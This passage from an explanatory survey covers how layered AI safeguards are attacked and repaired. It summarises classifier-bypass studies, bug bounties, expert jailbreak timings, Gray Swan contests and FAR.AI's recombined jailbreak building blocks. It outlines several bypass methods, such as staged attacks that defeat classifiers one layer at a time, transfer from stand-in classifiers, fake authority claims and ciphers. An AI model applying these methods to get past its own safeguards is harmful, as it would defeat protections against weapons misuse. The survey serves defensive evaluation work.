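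Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 90 percent of attacks are crude and each layer misses 2 percent of them, while the other 10 percent use a disguise that each layer misses 82 percent of the time. Every layer still misses 10 percent of attacks overall. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, the share that gets past all three is

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 5.5%

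This is 55 times the figure from simple multiplication. An attacker who notices that the disguise works will also use only that, and will then get through 0.82³, or 55 percent, of the time. Because the attacker chooses the mix of attacks, the worst case is higher than the 10 percent of the original mix that would get through if every layer missed exactly the same attacks.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested a layered system in this way. A harmful request had to get past an input classifier, the refusal training of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, and an output classifier. Three conventional attacks, including one that made 1,000 attempts at each request, had a success rate of zero against the best version of this system on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests for help with weapons. The conditions favored the defender because McKenzie and colleagues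 let the classifiers refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, though the harmless set included many that models often refuse by mistake.

The researchers then attacked the layers one at a time and combined the results into a single request. This staged attack succeeded on 71 percent of the requests in ClearHarm. For one sample request, ordinary rewording had left the input classifier's score at 0.9998, above the blocking threshold of 0.047. The staged attack lowered it to 0.014.

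The staged attack worked because the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. Suppose that one candidate text in a thousand gets past any given layer, and that the layers are independent. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a billion tries to get past three layers. An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt can work on one layer at a time and needs about 3,000 tries, provided the separate solutions work together. The effort is then the sum of the effort for each layer, rather than the product the defender expected.

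In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the additions that deceived the classifiers also made the model's answers less helpful, so the staged attack did worse than plain rewording does on a model without classifiers. The layers therefore gave some protection even after the attacker had defeated each of them. The 71 percent figure comes from the best of four combinations.

In a further test, the attackers developed their texts against a stand-in system with simpler classifiers, then used them on the real target and succeeded 33 percent of the time. This suggests that hiding a system's responses is not enough to protect it. However, to save time, McKenzie and colleagues checked which texts worked on the target's individual classifiers before choosing the best, which an outsider could not do directly. They say an outsider could test combinations on the whole system instead, but they did not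 try this. They also expect this version of the attack to fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, as some commercial output classifiers do.

The models in this experiment were small, and the system had no exchange classifier or activation probe, so the 71 percent figure is not an estimate for current commercial products. McKenzie and colleagues did, however, find weaknesses in the layered controls on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their parts separately. They recommend making all refusals look alike and sending every request through all the layers, so that attackers can't tell from the wording or the delay which layer blocked a request. They also advise developers not to release their classifiers or closely related models, because attackers can practice on them.

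Other researchers have measured how often layers fail together. The usual measure is φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks both miss

0.01 + 0.09 × φ

of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven stacked defenses on one open-weight model. φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, and more attacks got past the whole stack than multiplication predicted. With values in that range, two 10 percent layers would together miss about 4 to 8 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

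Safeguards may fail together because of the requests rather than the safeguards themselves. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which measured a seven-part stack of this kind, found that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of one attack on the undefended model agreed at a φ of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by an amount the experiment could detect. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71 percent of the association among pairs that did not include the safety classifier. The experiment could not show that the safeguards shared a weakness in their mechanisms. Developers still cannot multiply the safeguards' miss rates, because shared difficulty also means the failures are not independent. The cause does affect the remedy, though, because replacing one safeguard with a different kind may not help much if the same requests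 remain easy.

The number of layers was also a poor measure of protection in that stack. Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to an attack that succeeded 74 percent of the time without them. The safety classifier alone cut the success rate to 3 percent, but a second family of attacks, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that classifier 19 percent of the time.

Buying the layers from different companies may not make them independent either. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that models used as checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check. Nasr and colleagues also got past several filters used in combination. Layers are still worth having, but testers have to attack the whole system to measure the layers' joint miss rate, because they can't calculate it from separate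 tests of each layer.

### Access, queries and patience

Critics object that attackers in these experiments have more access, queries and patience than real ones. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally can't query an intrusion detector, and that simple changes made without feedback are the more practical threat.

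The objection is stronger for intrusion detectors than for chatbots, because companies let the public query chatbots. It also applies to few of the attacks described here. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, and the contestants who beat every challenge used no gradients.

Nasr and colleagues reply more generally that they assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, so that a system's safety doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. A defense can legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but that amount has to be far beyond anyone's reach. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

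That is a good answer to a developer who says a defence is robust. It is less help to someone estimating how often a control will fail in use, because an attack that takes a month of work will be rarer than one that takes an afternoon. McKenzie and colleagues report that their staged attack took 507 hours on a high-end processor, worth about $1,000, and that the version built on a stand-in took 15 hours, worth about $30. Neither figure includes the considerable cost of finding settings that worked.

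Detection is probably a bigger obstacle than money for such an attacker. At the published settings, one run of the staged attack against the input classifier works out at roughly 260,000 queries, and McKenzie and colleagues made 20 runs. A company that reviews suspicious accounts has a good chance of noticing that many queries. The version built on a stand-in needs only about 40 queries to the real system per request, which would be much harder to spot, but it succeeded less than half as often. Monitoring and bans may therefore force attackers to use weaker methods, a benefit that experiments without account monitoring cannot measure.

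The experiments on filters and agents also gave attackers unusual feedback. Nasr and colleagues' search attack used the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service doesn't have to reveal. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, whereas someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never learn what the agent did. But anyone who can buy access to the same agent can practise on it first.

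More recent attacks also show that success depends on how many queries the attacker can make. In 2025, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to hijack Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), 13 percent of attacks on the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries, and 34 percent succeeded at the full budget. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer models seem harder to hijack, though still vulnerable. The 2026 paper also reports that its attack was difficult to compare with earlier ones, because few researchers had published versions that others could run. A success rate under adaptive attack therefore depends partly on the skill of the attack's designer.

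AI agents are beginning to supply that skill. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needed its own. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents such as Claude Code wrote and improved attack algorithms without human intervention, and the resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier. The agents had full access to the models they attacked, so the result applies most directly to open-weight systems and to stand-ins for closed ones. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum test for any new defense.

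Adaptive attackers do sometimes fail. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model's instructions. In about 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defenses, the agent eventually beat every one that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task probably suits such a filter, because an application that holds the secrets can search for them in the answer. A filter for dangerous chemistry has no such list to check against. The result also doesn't prove that the filter will always protect secrets, because the model could in principle encode them. But withstanding an attacker that kept adapting is much better evidence of the filter's reliability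 than a clean score on a fixed list of old attacks.

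## Repeated rounds of attack and repair: why some attacks still succeed

Once developers learn how an attack worked, they can retrain the model or the filter, and the attackers can try again. Residual attack success is what remains after the developers have fixed the known weaknesses. A few studies have followed one control, or one line of models, through several such rounds.

### Three rounds against one filter

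*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model added one sentence to each short story, and a classifier had to block every addition in which a character was injured. The team chose this task because people without special training can recognize a failure.

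The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled passages and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages in which someone was injured but which the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team retrained the classifier after each round, and by the end its training data included almost 19,000 examples from attacks.

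Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final version. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. On ordinary passages, each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. With so few misses, this test could not have detected a modest improvement.

Most of the remaining failures predated the retraining. Passages that defeated the final classifier worked nearly as well against its predecessors, so the retraining had left many existing weaknesses in place and probably introduced few new ones.

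Four months later, Ziegler judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious continuation, but they "fell well short" of that. After the paper came out, one researcher needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent probability of being injurious, below even the very strict blocking threshold of 0.18 percent.

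Redwood Research offered several explanations. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat a few simple tricks. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the style of passages written with these tools, which would not make it more robust against someone who worked differently. The classifier was also small and never learned to classify the attack examples well, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would fail with a better model and more frequent retraining.

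### Repairing a prompt or a class

A repair may stop a single prompt or a whole attack class, and this makes a large difference to how long the repairs take. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers an attack process that hits one of N equally likely weaknesses at random in each round. If each repair covers only the weakness just found, then when k weaknesses remain, the next new discovery takes N/k rounds on average. Fixing all of them takes an average of

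N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

rounds. For 1,000 weaknesses that is about 7,500 rounds. Half of the weaknesses are gone after roughly 700, but the last one alone takes 1,000 rounds on average. If the same weaknesses fall into 50 classes of 20, and each repair covers a whole class, the total drops to about 225 rounds.

Repairs often cover more than the exact prompts a developer has seen. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes retraining a guard model on a few examples of each jailbreak, along with many similar ones generated automatically. The retraining substantially lowered the success rate of jailbreaks, including kinds that were not in the training data, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. But a developer can start such a repair only after noticing the jailbreak, and the paper lists real-time detection among the problems needing more research.

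Developers can also aim a repair at the condition that makes a class of attack possible. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) presents one patch for each of seven families of attacks on AI agents. One kind of patch checks that the user has authorization before the agent takes a privileged action, and another checks the cumulative effect of several steps before the agent takes them. The patches reduced attack success by 36 percentage points on average, but attacks that presented the harmful task as fiction or faked a trusted source still succeeded about 33 percentage points more often than attacks from the other five families. The tests replayed existing attacks, so the improvement measures protection only against attacks that aren't adapted to the patches.

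In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing ordinary software that contained vulnerabilities. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one case, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. Many of the rounds belonged to the same continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot also can't normally read the changes to its filters. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about AI safety controls, but the bypassed patch shows why a developer can't validate a repair just by rerunning the attack that prompted it.

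Some attacks succeed because the filter's categories never covered the harmful content they request. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a filter that its operators update from live traffic, distinguishes these failures from jailbreaks that are new in form. More examples of disguised requests may help with new forms, but they won't help with a missing category, because the developer has to decide that the content is forbidden before training the filter to block it.

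Anthropic made this broader kind of repair to its own classifiers in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier rather than training the output classifier on more examples of disguised answers. The new classifier removed the condition that many of the disguises depended on. Red teamers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query.

### Constitutional Classifiers under repeated attack

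Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually detailed public record of attack and repair. For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively participated, trying to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 per jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

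None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The controls failed on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four. The best attacks mainly exploited the grading. Participants rephrased a harmful question as a nearly harmless one, or obtained answers so long that they happened to match items in the marking scheme. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A developer who had tested only the classifier would have missed this error.

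In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a model with safeguards to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. A five-day test would have missed all four of these successes.

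In some ways, the test was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in live use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four generations of the system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

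| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one on the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

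The last row is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence. That comparison is still imperfect, because Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between trials.

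The result for the two-stage system also depended on who attacked it. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but expert red teamers outside the program found some. They needed automated tools and a great deal of effort to do so. When bounty participants find nothing, the result applies only to those people and the time they spent, so others may still find what they missed.

### What perfect repairs could leave

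Developers tend to first fix the weaknesses that attackers find most easily. *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) estimates how often the faults that remain in ordinary software can cause failures. The theory also applies to weaknesses in a safety control if one counts hours of attack instead of hours of use.

Suppose that attackers come across a certain weakness at an average rate of r times an hour, and that the developer repairs it perfectly the first time. The probability that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−rt). If it has survived, it still produces r successes an hour. Its expected contribution to the success rate after t hours is therefore

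r × e^(−rt)

After 3,000 hours, a weakness that attackers find once every 100 hours has almost certainly gone. One that they find once in a million hours has almost certainly survived, but it is too rare to matter much. The worst case lies in between. To find it, take the derivative with respect to r and set it to zero:

e^(−rt) × (1 − rt) = 0

The solution is r = 1/t, which makes the contribution 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No weakness can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so N weaknesses together contribute at most

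N/(et)

With 1,000 weaknesses and 3,000 hours of attack, the limit is 0.12 successes an hour, or about one every eight hours, even though every repair was perfect. A hundred people attacking at once could together expect up to twelve successes an hour.

The actual rate of successful attacks reaches this bound only if attackers find each weakness at the same rate, once per 3,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be too high for most real software, by a factor of less than ten. For example, if the rates at which attackers find weaknesses are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the actual rate is about a quarter of the bound, or one success every 34 hours.

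Doubling the hours of testing only halves the bound. To guarantee no more than one success per 10,000 hours from 1,000 initial weaknesses, attackers and developers would have to continue attacking and repairing the control for about 3.7 million hours. A control can therefore survive thousands of hours of red-teaming and still have many weaknesses, each too rare for the testers to have found.

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that each weakness causes failures at a constant rate, which requires a stable mix of inputs. They also assume that every failure is detected and repaired immediately, and that removing one weakness doesn't affect the failure rates of the others.

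They argue that moderate violations matter less in the long run. If each weakness causes d failures before anyone repairs it properly, the bound becomes d times as large. A faulty repair that creates a new weakness restarts the timing for that weakness alone. When a system's use changes, its failure rate can rise for a while and then settle. In field data from one generation of telephone exchanges, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum implied by the bound, but it fell again when engineers installed the equipment at new sites, probably because those sites used it differently.

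Attackers violate all three assumptions, most seriously the assumption of a constant rate. Ordinary users don't look for the faults that remain, but an attacker who keeps getting blocked will try something else. A jailbreak that took 3,000 hours to find may then work on nearly every attempt, including the first, for anyone who copies it. If the rate jumps like this, the formula no longer gives an upper limit on the damage.

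Attackers also have good reason to hide their successes, so a developer may not learn of a weakness for months. Retraining a classifier can change its scores on every input, so fixing one weakness may create another.

A further problem is that nobody knows how many weaknesses a language model has. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that in a program with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, repairs would not lower the failure rate at all. Their bound therefore can't be used to predict the failure rate of an AI safety control, but it does show why residual attack success is unsurprising: some attacks can still succeed even when every repair works and the attackers never adapt.

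### Stricter and looser blocking

A developer could stop many of the remaining attacks by blocking more, but that would also block more harmless requests. The classifiers in Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Even strict classifiers can miss attacks. Redwood's final classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, and contractors still found failures in under half an hour.

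Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues expanded their list of permitted topics, made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds, which cut refusals for the same subjects to about 1.74 percent of traffic. The new version also blocked more of the prompts from the bounty. But the red teamers had written those prompts to attack the old version, so the comparison favors the new one.

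Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate doctors, students and patients, but that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked because the answers could help with either research or weapons development.

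Loosening a filter can open new weaknesses. When nearly all biology was blocked, an attacker had to make a dangerous question look unrelated to biology. Now, disguising it as permitted biology may be enough. The retraining could also have closed some old gaps, so the overall effect on security is uncertain. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include an attack success rate for either version. Earlier red-teaming can't show whether the new classifier is more secure, because it tested one with a different boundary.

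### New models

Weaknesses that had largely disappeared in one model can return in its successor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Only two of its four attack families, tree search and one-shot persuasion, ran in full against all three models. In tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, develops the most promising ones and drops the rest. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. Each was used once on each of the 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed.

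| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success of persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success of both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attacks that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of tree search when the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success of persuasion when the model replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

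Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to tree search came from its not replying at all. When it did reply, tree search succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 was far easier to persuade than Fable 5 even among attacks that received a reply, so missing replies don't fully explain that difference.

The institute used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise but probably not all of it. Tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 percent for Fable 5 to 5.5 percent for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker should not have lowered that rate. The institute considers the direction of the change defensible but not its exact size. Nobody has rerun the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

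The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every level of agreement, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough. The tests did not model the filters and monitoring around a commercial product, so attacks would succeed less often against the complete systems.

Repeated repair can make older types of attack fail almost every time. Static disguises such as ciphers and fixed role-play templates succeeded in 0.17 percent of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5. But more than half of the successful tree searches against each Fable model succeeded at the first step, so a developer can't assume that only rare or laborious attacks are left.

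The three models also failed on different subjects. Across the two shared attack families, requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subject in the study. A developer who rechecked only the previous model's weak points could miss the worst ones in the new model.

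Attacks that succeed at the same rate can also become more dangerous as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose under 28 jailbreaks. When allowed to reason at length, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about five percentage points or less on four of five benchmarks and 24 points on the fifth. The jailbroken model still scored higher on all five than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

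## Tests of released models by experts, contests and benchmarks

Anthropic chose to publish a detailed record of repairs to the Constitutional Classifiers. For most other products, outsiders can find out how well the controls work only by attacking the system themselves. Some testers measure how long experts take to break the controls, some offer the public prizes for successful attacks, and some run the same attacks on several models and compare the results.

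### Hours of expert work

When the UK AI Security Institute tests a system's safeguards, it records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It looks for attacks that make the system give forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke one system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the other.

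The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort. An improvement is easy to believe, since the experts could no longer rely on a published trick. Its size is much less certain, because each time seems to come from a single search. Suppose that experts come across a working attack at a constant average rate, so that search times vary as much as the waiting times between random events. If two systems are equally hard to break, the probability that the search on the second takes at least k times as long as the search on the first is

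1/(1 + k)

For k = 40 this is 1/41, or about 2.4 percent, so the two systems were probably not equally hard to break. But a true fivefold difference would still produce a ratio of 40 or more about 11 percent of the time, and a true 400-fold difference would produce a ratio of 40 or less about 9 percent of the time. Search times probably vary less when experts work through a list of known ideas, which would narrow this range.

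The institute's other main finding, which doesn't depend on timing, is that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. One working attack is enough to prove that a system can be broken, but it doesn't show how often a less skilled attacker would succeed. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It also warns that obtaining an answer doesn't necessarily create a risk, because a novice may be unable to use it.

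The time needed to jailbreak a model applies only to that model, one subject and one kind of access. The institute found that the same model could be much harder to break on biology than on other subjects. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work a company puts into its defenses and which products it applies them to. Some monitors cover only one subject, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying customers. Even within one subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

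It is hard to extend the comparison into 2026. Davies's team spent six hours getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, close to the seven hours in the 2025 report, but the subject was different and the team may have been looking for less than a universal jailbreak. The experts also improve with practice. If attackers and defenders improve at the same pace, the number of hours stays the same, even though an attacker with last year's skills would need longer.

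Hours of effort also don't measure what an attacker gains by succeeding. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for this test, so the results are not evidence about the safeguards. They do mean that seven hours of jailbreaking could give an attacker much more with one of the newer models than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

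### Open contests

Gray Swan has run public contests since September 2024 that award prizes for getting AI models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that contestants in the first one often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever contestants could usually do it within about a day.

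The contests later moved from chatbots to agents that use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which someone posing as a user persuaded an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records. In a later contest, participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results for 13 models and 37 kinds of harmful behavior. The organizers gave the models random names for each participant so nobody could choose a target by reputation. They also turned off extended reasoning for all but three models, to be fair to those that lack it. Since reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, some of the models tested without it may be more robust in normal use.

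The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has held further rounds of this contest through 2026. Gray Swan's largest recent contest with published totals ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and drew 4,508 participants, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The success rates of the two contests depend heavily on what the organizers count as an attempt.

| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
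|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, counted by chat | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Prompt injection, counted by submission | 464 | 13 | 67,634 | 8,648 | 12.8% |
| November 2026, counted by message | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

In the prompt-injection contest, contestants could try an attack several times in chats before submitting it for judging. The success rate per submission is four times the rate per chat because contestants mostly submitted attacks that already seemed to work. In the November contest, every user message counts as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in success has a success rate of 10 percent. The drop from 12.8 to 2.8 percent is therefore not evidence that models became safer.

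Comparisons within one contest are more useful, because the same crowd attacks all the models under the same rules. In November, contestants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra with 0.3 percent of their attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with 11.4 percent. But contestants choose how much time to spend on each model. If beginners give up on a difficult model and only the best contestants continue, the attack success rate will be higher than if everyone had attacked it equally.

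Contest results also depend on who enters. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in November broke any model. Kahn reports that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The most successful contestant in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. If such people lose interest as the tasks become more technical, success rates will fall even if the models stay the same.

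Prizes may help keep skilled people involved. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest prompt-injection contest, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the most realistic red-teaming contest so far, because contestants attack the software that runs agents in real products.

Researchers can also try attacks from contests on other models to see whether they transfer. The UK AI Security Institute compared the average success rate of selected contest attacks on various models with those models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The squared correlation was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Making a model more capable apparently does little to protect it from known attacks.

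Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests to test new models. In its tests on help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4 percent of single attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 5.7 percent. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. These reused attacks do not adapt to the model being tested. A low rate may mean that a model has strong general defenses, or only that its developer has trained it on similar attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make such training less likely.

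### FAR.AI's recombined jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI wanted to run identical attacks on every model, without depending on which contestants turned up. They assemble each attack from a set of 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 are core strategies that can carry a harmful request, such as a technical manual with a missing chapter for the model to fill in. Another 21 support the request, for instance with a false claim of authority. A further 17 transform the content, using methods such as ciphers and images of text, and the last six are follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply. Each valid combination of blocks is called a variant, and there are more than 100 million of them.

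The team tested 1,000 variants that a program had assembled at random and 500 that one experienced red teamer had put together by hand. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 for each. Half of the requests stated a harmful purpose openly, and the rest asked for technical details that have little use except to cause harm.

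The researchers tested the variants in three stages because running every variant on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each variant on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. Finally, they ran the variants that passed both stages on all 72 requests and called a variant universal for a subject if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of them. The counts below include every variant that was universal for at least one subject.

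| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The red teamer's experience made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert variants were universal, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 percent and 1.8 percent. The expert had not tailored the variants to any model or subject, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

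Both methods found much the same weak points, though. Ranking the ten combinations of these two models and five subjects by random success rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by expert success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random testing may therefore be enough to show a developer which subjects need work, even if it greatly underestimates how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Some building blocks raised the success rate for both models and nearly every subject, while others helped only in some cases.

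A test limited to biology would have shown only improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. The expert variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

Filters probably help explain this pattern. When the researchers sent their requests without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80 percent of the biology requests before the model answered. Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other subjects, and Grok blocked a substantial share only in chemistry. Such filters aren't the only effective defense, since GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few chemistry or explosives requests in advance and still had no universal jailbreaks in either subject.

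In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave says developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He adds that harmful and harmless questions are easier to separate in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. If so, stronger filters for chemistry may also block more legitimate work.

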